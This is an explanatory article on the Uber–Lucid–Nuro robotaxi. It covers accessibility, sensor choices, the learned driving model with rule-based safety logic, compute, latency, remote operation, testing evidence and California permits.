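Uber tells riders to close the trunk by hand but gives no such instruction about the cabin doors. Its guidelines for partners mention detecting when passengers open a door while the car is moving or stopped mid-trip, and keeping everyone safe if that happens. If a passenger leaves a door open after the trip, the main problem is the labour needed to close it. Lucid's descriptions of the robotaxi don't mention self-closing doors, so Uber would probably have to message the rider, ask a passer-by or send someone from its field support teams, which already handle lost items and towing. If one in 500 trips required a 30-minute visit, a fleet making 10,000 trips a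 day would need ten hours of work a day to shut doors.

### Disabled riders

In its policy paper *Unlocking the Promise of Autonomy* (2026), Uber argues that self-driving cars could greatly help people who can't drive, but admits that removing the driver creates a gap for riders who need physical help. When the paper came out, Uber's president, Andrew Macdonald, included accessibility among the concerns that "can't be an afterthought", according to Axios' *Uber tries a different playbook with robotaxi policy push* (2026).

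Much of the Gravity's information is visual. A blind rider can't read initials on the roof or watch an animation of the car giving way. The *Fully Accessible Autonomous Vehicles Checklist*, from the disability-rights group DREDF, calls for audio as well as visual controls, voice commands and a way for blind riders to find the car when it arrives. The horn button could help riders find the car, and Uber says service animals are always welcome. But the companies' launch material describes lights, touchscreens and pictures, with no mention of spoken updates, so it's unclear how much of the checklist the Gravity will meet.

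Whether wheelchair users can ride in the Gravity depends largely on whether they can move to a car seat. Someone with a folding wheelchair may be able to get in, and the trunk probably has room for the chair, since Kelley Blue Book lists 21.3 cubic feet of cargo space. The harder part is lifting the chair in and closing the trunk, which Uber drivers often do now. Uber says riders with folding wheelchairs are among those who rely on such help.

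A person who has to stay in a power wheelchair needs a vehicle with a ramp or lift and a way to secure the chair. The companies' main public descriptions of the Gravity robotaxi mention none of these. Adding them would be difficult because builders of wheelchair-accessible minivans usually lower the floor to make headroom and a gentler ramp, and the Gravity's battery is under the floor.

Uber writes in its policy paper that manufacturers now have a chance to "build accessible vehicles from the ground up". But for this robotaxi, Lucid kept the frame and body of the Gravity, a family SUV that wasn't designed to carry someone seated in a wheelchair.

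The law may not force companies to make robotaxis wheelchair-accessible. The U.S. Access Board's *Public Forum on Inclusive Design of AVs* explains that federal guidelines for accessible buses and vans require a ramp, a lift or level boarding, and that at least one of these must work from the roadway where there's no curb. But the Department of Transportation, not the Board, decides which vehicles the rules cover. Wheelchair Travel's *Autonomous Taxis Won't Be Accessible With Laws Like These* argues that state laws written to stop cities from regulating ride-hailing now protect robotaxi companies from wheelchair mandates. It also notes that General Motors' Cruise subsidiary was developing a wheelchair-accessible robotaxi, which GM abandoned when it stopped funding the project in 2024.

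According to Waymo's *Wheelchair-accessible vehicles*, riders in San Francisco and Los Angeles who can't use its driverless cars can request an accessible vehicle with a human driver through the same app. Uber is well placed to do the same because it already has drivers, and it argues in its paper that a mixed network serves people who need a driver's help. This is only fair if those vehicles arrive about as quickly as the robotaxis and cost about the same. For now, someone who can't leave a power wheelchair will probably need a different vehicle with a human driver.

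## How Nuro's system drives the car

The Nuro Driver uses sensors, software and a computer to do the work of a human driver. To turn right at a crosswalk, for example, it has to detect people, predict what they will do, decide whether to wait, and brake if so. It repeats this cycle many times a second.

### A right turn with a pedestrian on the corner

Suppose a Gravity has a green light and is turning right at 10 mph. The crosswalk on the side street is 12 metres ahead, and a woman on the corner is 4 metres from the point where the car would cross it. The car would reach that point in 2.7 seconds. At a normal walking pace, she would reach it in 2.9. (The numbers are invented, and in real software the steps overlap.)

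The car first has to detect the pedestrian. Its cameras capture her shape and the lit walk signal, lidar measures her distance, and radar measures whether she is getting closer. The software combines these measurements into a track, a running record of one object's type, position, size and speed.

Then it has to predict what she will do. She has the signal, but she's looking at her phone, so the software might give her a 70% chance of walking and a 30% chance of staying put. The car should yield even if those odds are reversed, because an unnecessary stop delays the car by a few seconds, while driving on could kill her if she walks.

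To plan, the system compares the paths and speeds available to the car. The car could continue, creep forward or stop 2 metres before the crosswalk. Stopping there requires a deceleration of 1 m/s², which passengers would barely notice. If a parked van had hidden the woman until the car was 4 metres from its stopping point, stopping at the same point would require a deceleration of 2.5 m/s².

Finally, Nuro's software sends a deceleration request to Lucid's vehicle, which slows down. Tilo Schwarz of Nuro told Dickmann (2026), in an interview for Driving Vision News, that the link to the car can be compact, with signals for steering, braking and acceleration, plus some for status and safety. If the woman steps back onto the curb half a second later, the software produces a new prediction over the next few cycles and the car can move off.

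### What the sensors measure

A camera records light, so it can capture colour, lettering and the direction someone is facing. It doesn't measure distance, so software has to estimate it from the picture. A crude program that assumed everyone was 1.7 metres tall would calculate that a 1.2-metre-tall child standing 20 metres away was 28 metres away. Modern networks use better clues, such as where the child's feet touch the road, but the result is still an estimate.

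Lidar sends out laser pulses and times the echoes. A pulse takes about 133 billionths of a second to reach someone 20 metres away and come back, and thousands of such measurements give the shape of the scene in three dimensions, even in the dark. The Gravity uses solid-state units, which don't have the large spinning head of older lidars. Each has a limited field of view, so a car needs several to cover every direction.

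Radar does something similar with radio waves, which get through fog and rain far better than light does. It also measures speed directly, from the change in the echo's frequency, but only along the line between the sensor and the object. Someone crossing straight in front of a stationary car is neither approaching nor receding, so this measurement reveals little about their walking speed. Ordinary radar also gives little detail. NVIDIA's *How Does a Self-Driving Car See?* notes that it can't tell different types of vehicle apart. The imaging radars among Nuro's sensors produce a more detailed picture, though less detailed than lidar's.

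| Situation | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun behind a pedestrian | May lose the person in the glare | Usually good | Good |
| Unlit street at night | Depends on headlights and exposure | Good | Good |
| Dense fog | Poor | Poor | Good range, little detail |
| Colour of a traffic light | Good | None | None |
| Mud on the sensor | Poor | Poor | Often usable |

The car may also have microphones for detecting sirens. NVIDIA's *Ready to Roll*, which introduced Nuro's licensing business, listed them among the planned features of the next Nuro Driver, along with a system for removing dirt from the sensors. Microphones would help when a building at a corner hides an approaching fire engine from all the other sensors.

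The sensors in the halo have a view over parked cars, but the roof itself can hide the ground beside the vehicle. For example, a sensor 10 centimetres above a 1.7-metre-high roof and half a metre in from its edge couldn't detect the ground within 8.5 metres of that edge. A one-metre-tall child standing 3 metres from the edge would be completely hidden. Designers can reduce this blind spot by raising the sensor, moving it to the edge or adding others lower down, such as in the fenders.

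Nuro has made its roof equipment lower over time. *Nuro Driver's next-gen sensor architecture revealed* (Awan, 2025) reproduces a company diagram comparing the new profile with the taller previous one. A lower unit looks better and creates less drag, but the car then relies more on the sensors in its body.

The CES announcement named the types of sensor but not their number, range or suppliers. kvynlim (2026) says in *Nuro*, an outsider's compilation of the company's technical posts, that about 30 sensors feed Nuro's perception software, but that isn't a count for the Gravity. Schwarz says Nuro used to build its own radar and lidar because suppliers had nothing good enough, and now buys standard automotive units. Nuro still advertises a "proprietary sensor suite" on its product page. Both descriptions could be accurate if Nuro designs the sensor arrangement and buys the parts.

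### Cameras alone, or cameras with lidar and radar

Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* traces the dispute over sensors to 2016. For nearly two decades before that, engineers had agreed that a self-driving car needed several kinds of sensor to make up for one another's weaknesses. Tesla then bet that a car could drive itself using cameras and enough computing power, without lidar. Contrary Research contrasts this approach with that of Waymo and the other robotaxi companies, which use lidar.

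A mix of sensor types helps mostly in unusual conditions. On a clear afternoon, a good camera system might detect a woman at a crosswalk as reliably as any other system. When the sun is low behind her, lidar could be the only sensor that detects her clearly until the car is much closer. Adding more cameras doesn't solve the problem, because cameras pointing into the same sun are likely to fail together.

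Schwarz says Nuro keeps cameras, radar and lidar by default unless it can prove that one of them contributes nothing to safety in the conditions where the car will drive. He adds that a camera-only system could beat the average human in many ways and still not be the best design for a car with no driver. Requiring that proof before removing a sensor is sensible for a robotaxi, though Nuro has a commercial interest in defending the design it sells.

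Using only cameras also has advantages. Cameras are cheap, small and already on most new cars, which is how Tesla can collect driving data from a huge number of customers' vehicles. People drive mainly by sight, so the information a driver needs must usually be visible. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has argued that extra sensors can make a car less safe, because the software has to decide which one to rely on when their readings conflict.

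Disagreement between sensors is an engineering problem, but it can also be useful. If a camera shows an empty crosswalk and lidar shows a solid object a metre wide, the car at least has a reason to slow down that a car with only cameras would lack.

The best current evidence for using cameras alone is that Tesla carries passengers without a supervisor in parts of Texas and Florida. People who said this was impossible without lidar were wrong. The best evidence for a mix of sensors that includes lidar is Waymo's much larger driverless service. But neither record isolates the effect of lidar. Koopman points out in *To Lidar or Not To Lidar* that Tesla also differs from its rivals in the size of its data-gathering fleet, its reluctance to confine cars to mapped areas and its reliance on end-to-end learning. If Tesla's cars crash more or less often than Waymo's, any of these differences could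 be the reason.

Technical progress is strengthening the case for both cameras and lidar. Waymo (2026) describes a new 17-megapixel camera that picks out detail in deep shadow while headlights shine straight at it, which weakens a standard objection to cameras. Waymo still uses lidar and radar alongside it. Li (2026) and 15 co-authors trained a perception model called STELLAR on 50 million driving examples, using lidar, radar and map data as well as camera images. Companies that use lidar can therefore train on a huge scale, although they need more expensive cars to gather the data.

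Cost is a weaker argument against lidar in a robotaxi than in a private car. If lidar added $2,000 to the price of a robotaxi that drove 300,000 miles, it would cost less than one cent a mile. Schwarz expects lidar to keep getting cheaper and radar to keep getting sharper, and says it is undecided which will win. Nuro might eventually drop lidar, but starting with more kinds of sensor is safer for a company that has about 100 Gravitys and no huge customer fleet to learn from.

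### The learned model and the safety logic

At CES the companies said Nuro's "end-to-end AI foundation model" combines AI with "clear, verifiable safety logic", which is a very different kind of software.

A foundation model is a large neural network trained on broad data that can be used for many tasks. In an end-to-end system, training can adjust every step from sensor data to driving decision. In the older method, engineers built perception, prediction and planning separately and decided what information each part passed to the next. If the planner received only a pedestrian's position and speed, it could not account for the phone in her hand.

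Nuro's perception software began as many small models, each with its own task and sensors. Nuro explains in a post, *Unified Perception Model* (2024), that these models were repeating the same early processing. It also expected that a shared model could use what it learned from other tasks to improve on those with few labelled examples. For example, Nuro might have millions of labelled images of people walking but only a few thousand of people on crutches, and much of what helps a network recognise one group helps with the other.

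The replacement is a single model that takes in data from all the sensors and handles many tasks. According to kvynlim, a separate encoder first processes the data from each type of sensor. The model then places the results in a shared grid of small cubes, called voxels, so that a camera image and a lidar echo of the same person end up in the same place. It also lines up data from successive moments, so the software can keep tracking the woman on the corner if she passes behind a lamp post.

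A Nuro job advertisement, *Senior ML Research Scientist Perception Foundation Encoder*, describes a similar system but adds audio to the inputs. The compressed inputs go to the software that detects objects, maps the road and interprets unusual scenes. They also go to "learned behavior", which suggests that the driving model gets richer information than a list of objects.

Nuro advertises a "language-aligned behavior world model" for driving decisions. A world model predicts how a scene will change, including in response to the car's own actions. Nuro says its model makes human-like decisions and pairs them with reasoning in words. Understanding AI's *How transformer-based networks are improving self-driving software* reports that the company had already used methods from language models in its delivery robots, and that its chief operating officer, Andrew Chapin, said they made the robots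 drive more smoothly and confidently. A language model learns to predict the next word from the words before it, and a driving model can use similar methods to predict where a cyclist will go from the cyclist's recent movements.

Learning helps most in situations that are hard to put into rules. Aurora, another self-driving developer, gives the example of merging into a small gap. A driver in the next lane who slows slightly may be inviting the car in, or the slowing may mean nothing, and no simple list of conditions is enough to distinguish the two. Schwarz gives the example of a police officer waving traffic through, because nobody can write code for every possible gesture.

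The system includes safety logic because a learned model can be wrong in ways that nobody expected. A rule might forbid the car from entering a crosswalk if a person could reach the car's path within two seconds. Engineers can check that this rule gives the intended answer for every relevant combination of distance and speed. They can only test a large neural network on a large sample of its inputs, because it takes in whole scenes and the number of possible scenes is practically unlimited.

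So "verifiable" applies to the logic, not to the car's driving as a whole. Engineers may prove that the crosswalk rule works as written, but its two-second threshold could still be wrong for a child who suddenly runs.

To apply such a rule, the car needs people's locations in a form that ordinary code can use. Schwarz says this is one reason Nuro prefers a hybrid design to "a purely end-to-end black box". Its software still produces identifiable objects, classes and tracks, which let engineers measure how well it works and enforce safety constraints. The CES announcement therefore uses "end-to-end" loosely. Nuro also titled an April 2026 blog post *The Architecture Debate: E2E Systems and the Myth of AV 2.0*. "AV 2.0" is a common label for driving systems that rely almost entirely on learning.

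Nuro's hybrid is close to the design of Waymo, the company with the most driverless experience. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model whose parts exchange rich learned data. The model also outputs compact descriptions of objects and roads, so the system can check its own decisions while driving.

### When the two parts disagree

Suppose the learned model generates a plan to keep turning because the woman is absorbed in her phone, but a check against the crosswalk rule shows that she could be in the car's path within two seconds. Schwarz talks about enforcing safety constraints, which implies that the rule overrides the model and the car yields.

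Neither he nor the CES announcement explains how. The safety logic could reject the plan and request another, limit the car's speed or trigger an emergency stop. If a truck is following 5 metres behind, an emergency stop would protect the woman, but the truck might hit the Gravity from behind. A small, early reduction in speed could avoid both collisions.

If a delivery van blocks the lane, a human driver checks for oncoming traffic and crosses the centre line to get past. A car that could never cross the line would have to wait until the van moved. The software therefore needs some limits that allow exceptions and others that don't, and it isn't clear from the interview which of Nuro's limits are absolute.

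It would be much worse if both parts agreed and were wrong. If the perception model missed the woman completely, there would be no track of her for the crosswalk rule to apply to, so the plan would pass the check. Safety logic that depends on learned perception can catch bad decisions only about people the car has detected.

One defence is a separate check on less processed data, which might slow the car for any solid group of lidar points in its path, whatever the object is. Schwarz says Nuro tests its "safety monitors" as separate modules, and kvynlim mentions fallbacks for the learned perception software. Neither describes how independent the monitors and fallbacks are from the main model, though their value depends heavily on that independence.

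### Maps

A map can prepare the car for things it hasn't yet detected, such as a crosswalk around the corner, the height of a traffic light behind a truck, or a lane that becomes right-turn-only in 200 metres. According to kvynlim, Nuro has mapped its operating areas in centimetre-level detail, using an automated process that people check.

Such maps are expensive to keep current. If a road crew moves the crosswalk 5 metres, a car that relies on the old map may stop in the wrong place. Nuro says it is developing software that combines cheaper, less exact map data with live sensor data. Kvynlim describes how the model learns from maps that are sometimes out of date, so that it uses the map where it matches the road and the sensors where it doesn't.

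The car also has to know where it is on the map. Satellite positioning can be several metres off between tall buildings, which is enough to put the car in the wrong lane. One method described in Nuro's posts compares the lidar picture of the street with aerial images. The software shifts and rotates one over the other in small steps until curbs and buildings line up.

If this works well, Nuro could enter a new city without surveying every street in such detail. That would help in Houston, and would help more if Uber and Lucid ever expand the service to dozens of cities. But the Gravity would still have to stay within approved areas, because a map of a road isn't evidence that the car can drive there safely.

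### The Nvidia computer

All this software runs on Nvidia's DRIVE AGX Thor, whose main processor uses the Blackwell design. Blackwell suits the large neural networks used in language models and, increasingly, in driving models. Arm, which designs processor cores, said in RoboticsTomorrow's *Nuro Expands Autonomous Technology Leadership with a New Business Model* (2024) that its Neoverse V3AE technology would also power the Nuro Driver.

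Kvynlim puts one Thor chip's peak at 1,000 trillion operations a second with eight-bit numbers. Nvidia also advertises 2,000 trillion for a single chip, but with four-bit numbers. An eight-bit number can take 256 different values and a four-bit number only 16, so the faster format rounds more coarsely. This makes some parts of a network less accurate but has little effect on others. Headline figures for two car computers are comparable only if both use the same format.

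A chip running at its peak speed for eight-bit operations could do 100 trillion of them in a tenth of a second. Real software does fewer, partly because the processor sometimes waits for data from memory.

Nvidia provides the computer and its operating system, DriveOS. Schwarz says that Nvidia supplies the lower layers of software for the Uber programme, such as the code that communicates with the hardware, while everything above the operating system is Nuro's. Nuro's code therefore determines whether the car stops for the woman at the crosswalk.

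The companies described Thor at CES as part of Nvidia's DRIVE Hyperion platform, a reference design that carmakers can adapt. 42HOW's *Is Nvidia Ready to Dominate Autonomous Driving?* describes Hyperion as the bottom layer of a "five-layer cake", covering the computing chips and sensors. An operating layer called Halos OS, unrelated to the halo on the Gravity's roof, sits above it. Hyperion 10 is the version for Level 4. The Gravity uses Thor but may not have Hyperion's standard sensors. Schwarz's account of buying sensors from several large suppliers suggests that Nuro chose its own.

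A driverless car also needs a backup in case a computer fails. Hyperion 10 includes two Thor computers, and kvynlim reports that all of Nuro's vehicle platforms have redundant computing so that a car can make a controlled stop after a single failure. The CES announcement didn't mention a second computer in the Gravity.

If the driving software needs the full power of both computers, neither can fully replace the other. If one failed, the other would have to run a simpler program that could keep the car in its lane, avoid obstacles and find a place to stop. Alternatively, each computer could be powerful enough to drive the car alone, but this would cost more and leave half the capacity idle on a normal day.

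### Why a tenth of a second matters

The car keeps moving while the computer works. The table gives the distance it covers in each tenth of a second.

| Speed | Distance in 0.1 seconds |
|---|---|
| 10 mph | 0.4 metres |
| 25 mph | 1.1 metres |
| 45 mph | 2.0 metres |
| 65 mph | 2.9 metres |

Small delays at each stage between the camera and the brakes add up. Nuro's launch material gives no delay figures for the Gravity, so the ones below are invented. If capturing an image took 0.05 seconds, perception 0.1, prediction and planning 0.05, and the brakes' response 0.1, the total would be 0.3 seconds. At 45 mph, the Gravity would travel 6 metres, more than its own length, before it began to slow.

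The slowest cycles matter more than the average. If the software normally takes 0.2 seconds but one cycle in a thousand takes 0.6, then at ten cycles a second a slow one would occur about every 100 seconds. If someone stepped out at that moment, a car going 45 mph would travel 8 metres further before responding. A car's operating system therefore has to run urgent tasks on time in every cycle.

This also limits how large the driving model can be. A bigger network may recognise more, but it usually takes longer to run, and Nuro has advertised for someone who can balance a model's performance against its delay on the car. Kvynlim reports that Nuro built its own compiler, FTL ("Faster Than Light"), which can convert models to use less precise numbers and split them across several processors.

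Another solution is to keep the slowest reasoning out of immediate decisions such as braking. Waymo (2026) compares its system to thinking fast and slow. A fast component processes combined sensor data for immediate control, while larger models that connect images with language interpret rare and complicated scenes. If a hand-painted sign warns that a bridge is out, the car can take a second or two to interpret it, as long as the fast component is still checking for pedestrians.

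### Lucid's other self-driving projects

Lucid also has a separate project with Nvidia, announced in October 2025, to develop self-driving cars for private buyers. These cars will use Nvidia's driving software, DRIVE AV, instead of Nuro's. Lucid plans to start with better driver assistance for the Gravity and eventually reach Level 4. Marc Winterhoff, then Lucid's interim chief executive, declined to give a date for full autonomy, according to TTNews' *Lucid Partners With Nvidia on Self-Driving Cars*.

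A robotaxi project without Nuro followed a year later. The ride-hailing company Bolt plans to use at least 25,000 Lucid robotaxis in Europe with Nvidia's Alpamayo software (Lambert, 2026, *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software*).

| Project | Driving software | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's Gravity robotaxi | Nuro Driver | Driverless tests since November 2026 |
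| Lucid cars for private buyers | Nvidia DRIVE AV | No date for Level 4 |
| Bolt's Lucid robotaxis | Nvidia Alpamayo | Data collection in Madrid from 2027 |

If a private owner's Gravity handles a crosswalk badly with Nvidia's software, that is almost no evidence of how Uber's robotaxi, which runs Nuro's software, would behave. But a fault in the brakes or in a shared Nvidia chip could affect both cars. The Bolt deal shows that Nuro's partners can buy driving software elsewhere, and that Nvidia, which supplies Nuro's computer and has invested in the company, also competes with it.

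### Help from a remote operator

Nuro includes remote monitoring and control in its Level 4 product. It says on its safety page that human operators can take control of a vehicle "if necessary". This goes further than remote assistance, in which a person advises the car but does not steer or brake it from a distance.

Human assistance would help at the crosswalk. If the woman is just chatting with a friend at the curb, a cautious car might wait for her through an entire green light. A person watching the video could quickly see that she doesn't intend to cross and tell the car that it may proceed, while the car kept checking that nobody stepped out.

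Remote driving is more fragile because it depends on the mobile network. If video took 0.15 seconds to reach the operator and the command took another 0.05 to return, a car at 45 mph would travel 4 metres during the delay, not counting the operator's reaction time. The connection might also drop. Remote driving is better suited to moving a stopped car slowly out of the way, and a Level 4 car can't depend on it to avoid a collision.

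The number of operators affects cost and reliability. Imagine 1,000 robotaxis that each need two minutes of help every three hours. On average, 11 would need help at any moment, so a team of 20 would probably be enough on a normal day. If a power cut darkened the traffic lights across a city, however, 200 cars could need help within a few minutes, and most would have to wait, perhaps in the middle of intersections. Nuro's product and safety pages don't give the number of cars each operator supervises or the usual waiting time.

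### From delivery robots to passengers

Nuro first developed its driving system on vehicles very different from the Gravity. Its first delivery robot, the R1, appeared in 2018 and was about half as wide as a sedan. The R2 followed in 2020. It had no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, and became the first self-driving vehicle to receive an exemption from federal safety standards. Kvynlim lists the R2's top speed as 25 mph. Nuro designed the larger R3 for 45 mph but paused production plans when it changed its business.

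The switch to licensing in September 2024 also changed how Nuro designed its software. Schwarz says Nuro learned from its robots that software closely integrated with one vehicle can end up tied to it. The company now tries to keep general driving skill separate from a thin layer that adapts it to each car, just as a person who can drive one car soon gets used to another. In the interview, he said Nuro had set up two new vehicle platforms from scratch in the previous year. Nuro counts nine across its history.

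Some of that skill should carry over well. Pedestrians, stop signs and double-parked vans look the same from a robot as from an SUV, and Nuro trains its perception models on data from different sets of sensors so that they don't depend on the quirks of any one set. Nuro also used modified Toyota Priuses, starting with its first grocery deliveries in 2018, so its experience isn't limited to small robots.

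The Gravity has much less room to spare in a lane than the R2. In a lane 3.3 metres wide, the R2 would have about 1.1 metres free on each side, while an SUV 2 metres wide has 65 centimetres. Jiajun Zhu, Nuro's co-founder, said in a conversation published by Greylock, an investor in Nuro, that a narrower vehicle has more room to avoid accidents. A 3,000-kilogram robotaxi at 45 mph would also carry about 606 kilojoules of energy into a crash, more than eight times the roughly 72 kilojoules the R2 carried at 25 mph.

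Nuro could also put safety before comfort because its robots carried only goods, according to a company safety post quoted in kvynlim's *Nuro Perception Stack*. It set the software for higher recall, meaning that it missed fewer real obstacles, and accepted harder stops. Higher recall usually brings more false alarms, such as a sharp stop for a piece of cardboard.

If Nuro makes the software less jumpy for passengers, it has to show that the software still responds as quickly to real people. The delivery record can't show this because it came from different settings.

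Nuro reports more than 2 million autonomous miles with no at-fault incidents. That is a good record, but "autonomous" miles can include tests with an operator at the wheel, and "at-fault" excludes collisions that Nuro attributes to others. Two million miles is also a small sample for judging rare events. Even if every mile had been driverless and typical of the coming service, zero incidents would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate of one per 670,000 miles or so. A fleet of 1,000 robotaxis, each driving 240 miles a day, would cover 670,000 miles in less than three days.

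## Testing, permits and the evidence on safety

Test driving alone can't prove that a robotaxi is safe, because serious crashes are too rare for a test fleet to measure their rate reliably. Developers therefore also build a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. California now requires a safety case under rules that its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted on April 28, 2026. According to the DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the safety case must cover a vehicle's hardware, software and operations.

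### What goes into a safety case

A safety case starts with a claim narrow enough to check. For the Gravity, the claim might be that the car can carry passengers with no one at the wheel in Palo Alto and three neighbouring cities, at up to 45 mph and in light rain at most, with an acceptably low risk of hurting anyone. Engineers then break this into smaller claims, such as that the software detects pedestrians at night, that the car can still stop after a brake unit fails, and that a remote operator responds quickly when the car gets stuck.

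Each smaller claim needs evidence and a reason to think the evidence is enough. For example, if the software detected a pedestrian in all of 5,000 night-time tests, but every test used an adult standing upright, the results show little about whether it would detect a child crouching to pick up a ball. A good reviewer spends most of their time looking for gaps like this.

Someone also has to decide what "acceptably low" means. It could mean fewer injuries than the average driver causes, or fewer than a sober and attentive driver would, which is a much harder standard. The DMV's announcement doesn't mention publishing safety cases, so the public may see only the resulting permit.

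### Simulation, closed courses and public roads

In a simulator, the driving software controls an imaginary car. An engineer can take one situation, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, and vary it. Combining 20 walking speeds, 25 distances and 20 car speeds gives 10,000 versions, all of which a large computer cluster can run without endangering anyone.

The software can pass all 10,000 simulated tests and still hit someone if the simulation is unrealistic. For example, the simulated pedestrians might always look before they cross, or the simulated brakes might be slightly better than the real ones.

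Closed-course tests use real tyres, brakes and sensors, and engineers control everything else. Faisal reports that Nuro ran driverless tests at its Las Vegas course before it removed the safety operators on public roads. These tests covered encounters with pedestrians and right-of-way violations, such as a driver running a stop sign. A crew might run a few dozen of them in a day.

The course also helps engineers check the simulator. If the simulated Gravity stops from 45 mph in 34 metres and the real one needs 37, the simulated stopping distance is 3 metres too short. The engineers then have to correct the simulator and rerun any test that the car passed by less than 3 metres.

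Testing on public roads exposes cars to situations that nobody thought to stage, like a mattress sliding off a pickup truck or a line of small children holding a rope. Engineers can then recreate and vary these situations in the simulator. But most road miles are uneventful, so a car can drive for months without encountering the situation it would handle worst.

A safety operator makes road tests much safer but also hides some of the results. If the operator brakes because the Gravity seems slow to react to a cyclist, engineers can only estimate, by replaying the moment in simulation, whether the car would have stopped by itself. The protection depends on the operator paying attention. Maxwell (2026) recalls in *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests In Bay Area* that the operator in Uber's fatal 2018 crash was watching a television show on her phone.

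### From supervised tests to an empty driver's seat

In October 2025, a Nuro spokesperson told Bloomberg that people were driving the first test Gravitys manually. Engineers can use such trips to check the sensors and record data before they let the software steer.

Nuro's software took over the driving in December 2025. According to Faisal, the supervised programme grew to run around the clock in the Bay Area and Houston.

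The supervised rides that Uber employees began booking through the app in April 2026 could reveal problems that don't show up when a car drives around empty, such as a pickup point on the wrong side of a busy street. But employees know the app, expect faults and have some interest in the project's success, so a good month of employee rides is weak evidence of how well the service would work for the public, including drunk passengers.

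The DMV also gave Nuro its driverless testing permit for the Gravity that month, according to *California approves Nuro for autonomous robotaxi pilot testing* (Awan, 2026). Some articles date the permit to May because Nuro announced it then, along with a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC).

The driverless tests announced on November 24 cover Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale, which are in Santa Clara County, roughly 30 to 40 miles south of San Francisco. Articles that place the tests in "San Francisco" are using the name for the wider Bay Area.

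The Next Web reported that the April employee rides took place in San Francisco. That is possible because a permit to test with a safety driver is valid on any public road in California. The driverless permit Nuro announced in May isn't valid on all of them, and it wouldn't allow an employee to repeat a ride across San Francisco without the operator.

Nuro knows these four cities well. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* list from March 2025 shows that the company already had permission to test its R2 delivery robot without a driver in all four. It could test the larger R3 in all but Sunnyvale, at the same 45 mph limit that the Gravity now has. Starting on familiar streets is sensible, but it means early results will reveal little about how the car handles San Francisco's steep hills, streetcars and double-parked trucks.

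Only tests without an operator in the car can show how often a robotaxi gets stuck and how long it takes to get it moving again. When a supervised car can't handle a row of traffic cones, the operator drives around them within seconds. A driverless car may block the lane until a remote worker helps or a crew arrives.

As of early December, the companies hadn't announced any step beyond these tests. They expect employees to take driverless rides in the coming months, Maxwell reports, and plan to add more Bay Area cities in 2027. The cars in Houston still had safety operators when the Bay Area tests began, according to GeekRadar.

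### California's two sets of permits

A robotaxi company in California needs permission from both the DMV and the CPUC. The DMV decides whether a car may drive itself on public roads. The CPUC, which regulates companies that carry passengers for hire, decides whether the company may use those cars to carry passengers and whether it may charge them. Covington's *California’s New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the DMV's new rules leave the CPUC's requirements unchanged.

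The DMV's process moves from testing with a safety driver to driverless testing and then to commercial deployment. David Estrada, then Nuro's chief legal and policy officer, described these stages in a blog post quoted by Robotics & Automation News (2021). The CPUC has pilot programmes, in which rides are free, and deployment programmes, in which companies can charge. Each type has a version with a safety driver and one without.

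| Activity | DMV permit | CPUC permit | Nuro's position with the Gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety operator | Testing with a driver | None | Allowed |
| Free passenger service with a safety operator | Testing with a driver | Drivered Pilot | Allowed since May 2026 |
| Testing with no one at the wheel | Driverless testing | None | Allowed since April 2026 |
| Free passenger service with no operator | Driverless testing | Driverless Pilot | No CPUC permit announced |
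| Paid service with no operator | Deployment | Driverless Deployment | No permits announced |

From May, Nuro could carry passengers in a Gravity with an operator and send out a Gravity with no operator, but it couldn't carry passengers without an operator. EVMagz reported at the time that Nuro was not permitted to offer passenger rides without a safety driver or to charge fares. Future Transport-News' *Nuro receives California permit to test robotaxi passenger service* also describes passenger pilots and driverless tests as separate activities.

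It's less clear whether Nuro needs a Driverless Pilot permit, the obvious candidate, for the driverless employee rides that come next. Kothari, Maxwell and GeekRadar don't mention one in their November articles, and the CPUC may not count every staff ride as a passenger service. The CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* records that Waymo corrected some of its early pilot figures because they had included miles driven for its own employees and for testing. Uber's employees could be treated differently because they don't work for Nuro, the permit holder, but they were already taking supervised rides in April, before Nuro announced its CPUC permit.

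Electrek reported in May that Nuro still needed two approvals to offer paid driverless rides, one of them a DMV deployment permit. The other has to come from the CPUC.

The DMV gave Nuro a driverless testing permit for its delivery robots in April 2020, making it the second company to get one, and later gave it a deployment permit. The DMV's March 2025 list shows that the deployment permit covered San Mateo and Santa Clara counties at 25 to 35 mph. This experience should help Nuro with the paperwork, but those robots carried no passengers, and the Gravity still needs its own approval.

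The Gravity's driverless testing permit covers the same two counties at up to 45 mph and also allows tests in light rain and fog, according to InsideEVs' *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Get California Permit That Tesla Hasn't Even Applied For*. In March 2025, Waymo's driverless permits covered much of the Bay Area and Los Angeles at all speeds and in all rain and fog. To open in San Francisco, Nuro would need the DMV to approve a third county and the move from testing to deployment.

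### What the new rules ask for

Under the April 2026 rules, a company developing a light vehicle must complete 50,000 test miles at each phase. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the requirement as applying to each level of driverless authorisation, and gives the figure for heavy trucks as 500,000 miles. Some provisions took effect immediately and the DMV is phasing in others, so the exact terms of an application can depend on its date.

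If Nuro ran ten Gravitys without operators for 150 miles a day each, they would cover the 50,000 miles in just over a month. A hundred cars would take less than four days.

The mileage rule is therefore useful for finding obvious faults but can't show that a car is as safe as a human driver. Even if a car completed 50,000 miles with no injuries, its true rate of injury crashes could be as high as about one every 17,000 miles, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an ordinary motorist driving 12,000 miles a year would hurt someone about every 17 months. Most of the evidence needed to persuade the DMV has to come from the safety case.

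The rules also require a company to respond to calls from police and firefighters within 30 seconds. Emergency officials can close a zone to driverless cars, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave. Both deadlines could be hard to meet after an earthquake, when many cars might need help at once.

Sidley explains that a remote driver needs a dedicated permit, while a remote assistant needs only an ordinary driving licence. Because Nuro's operators can take control of a car, at least some of them would presumably need the dedicated permit once that requirement applies.

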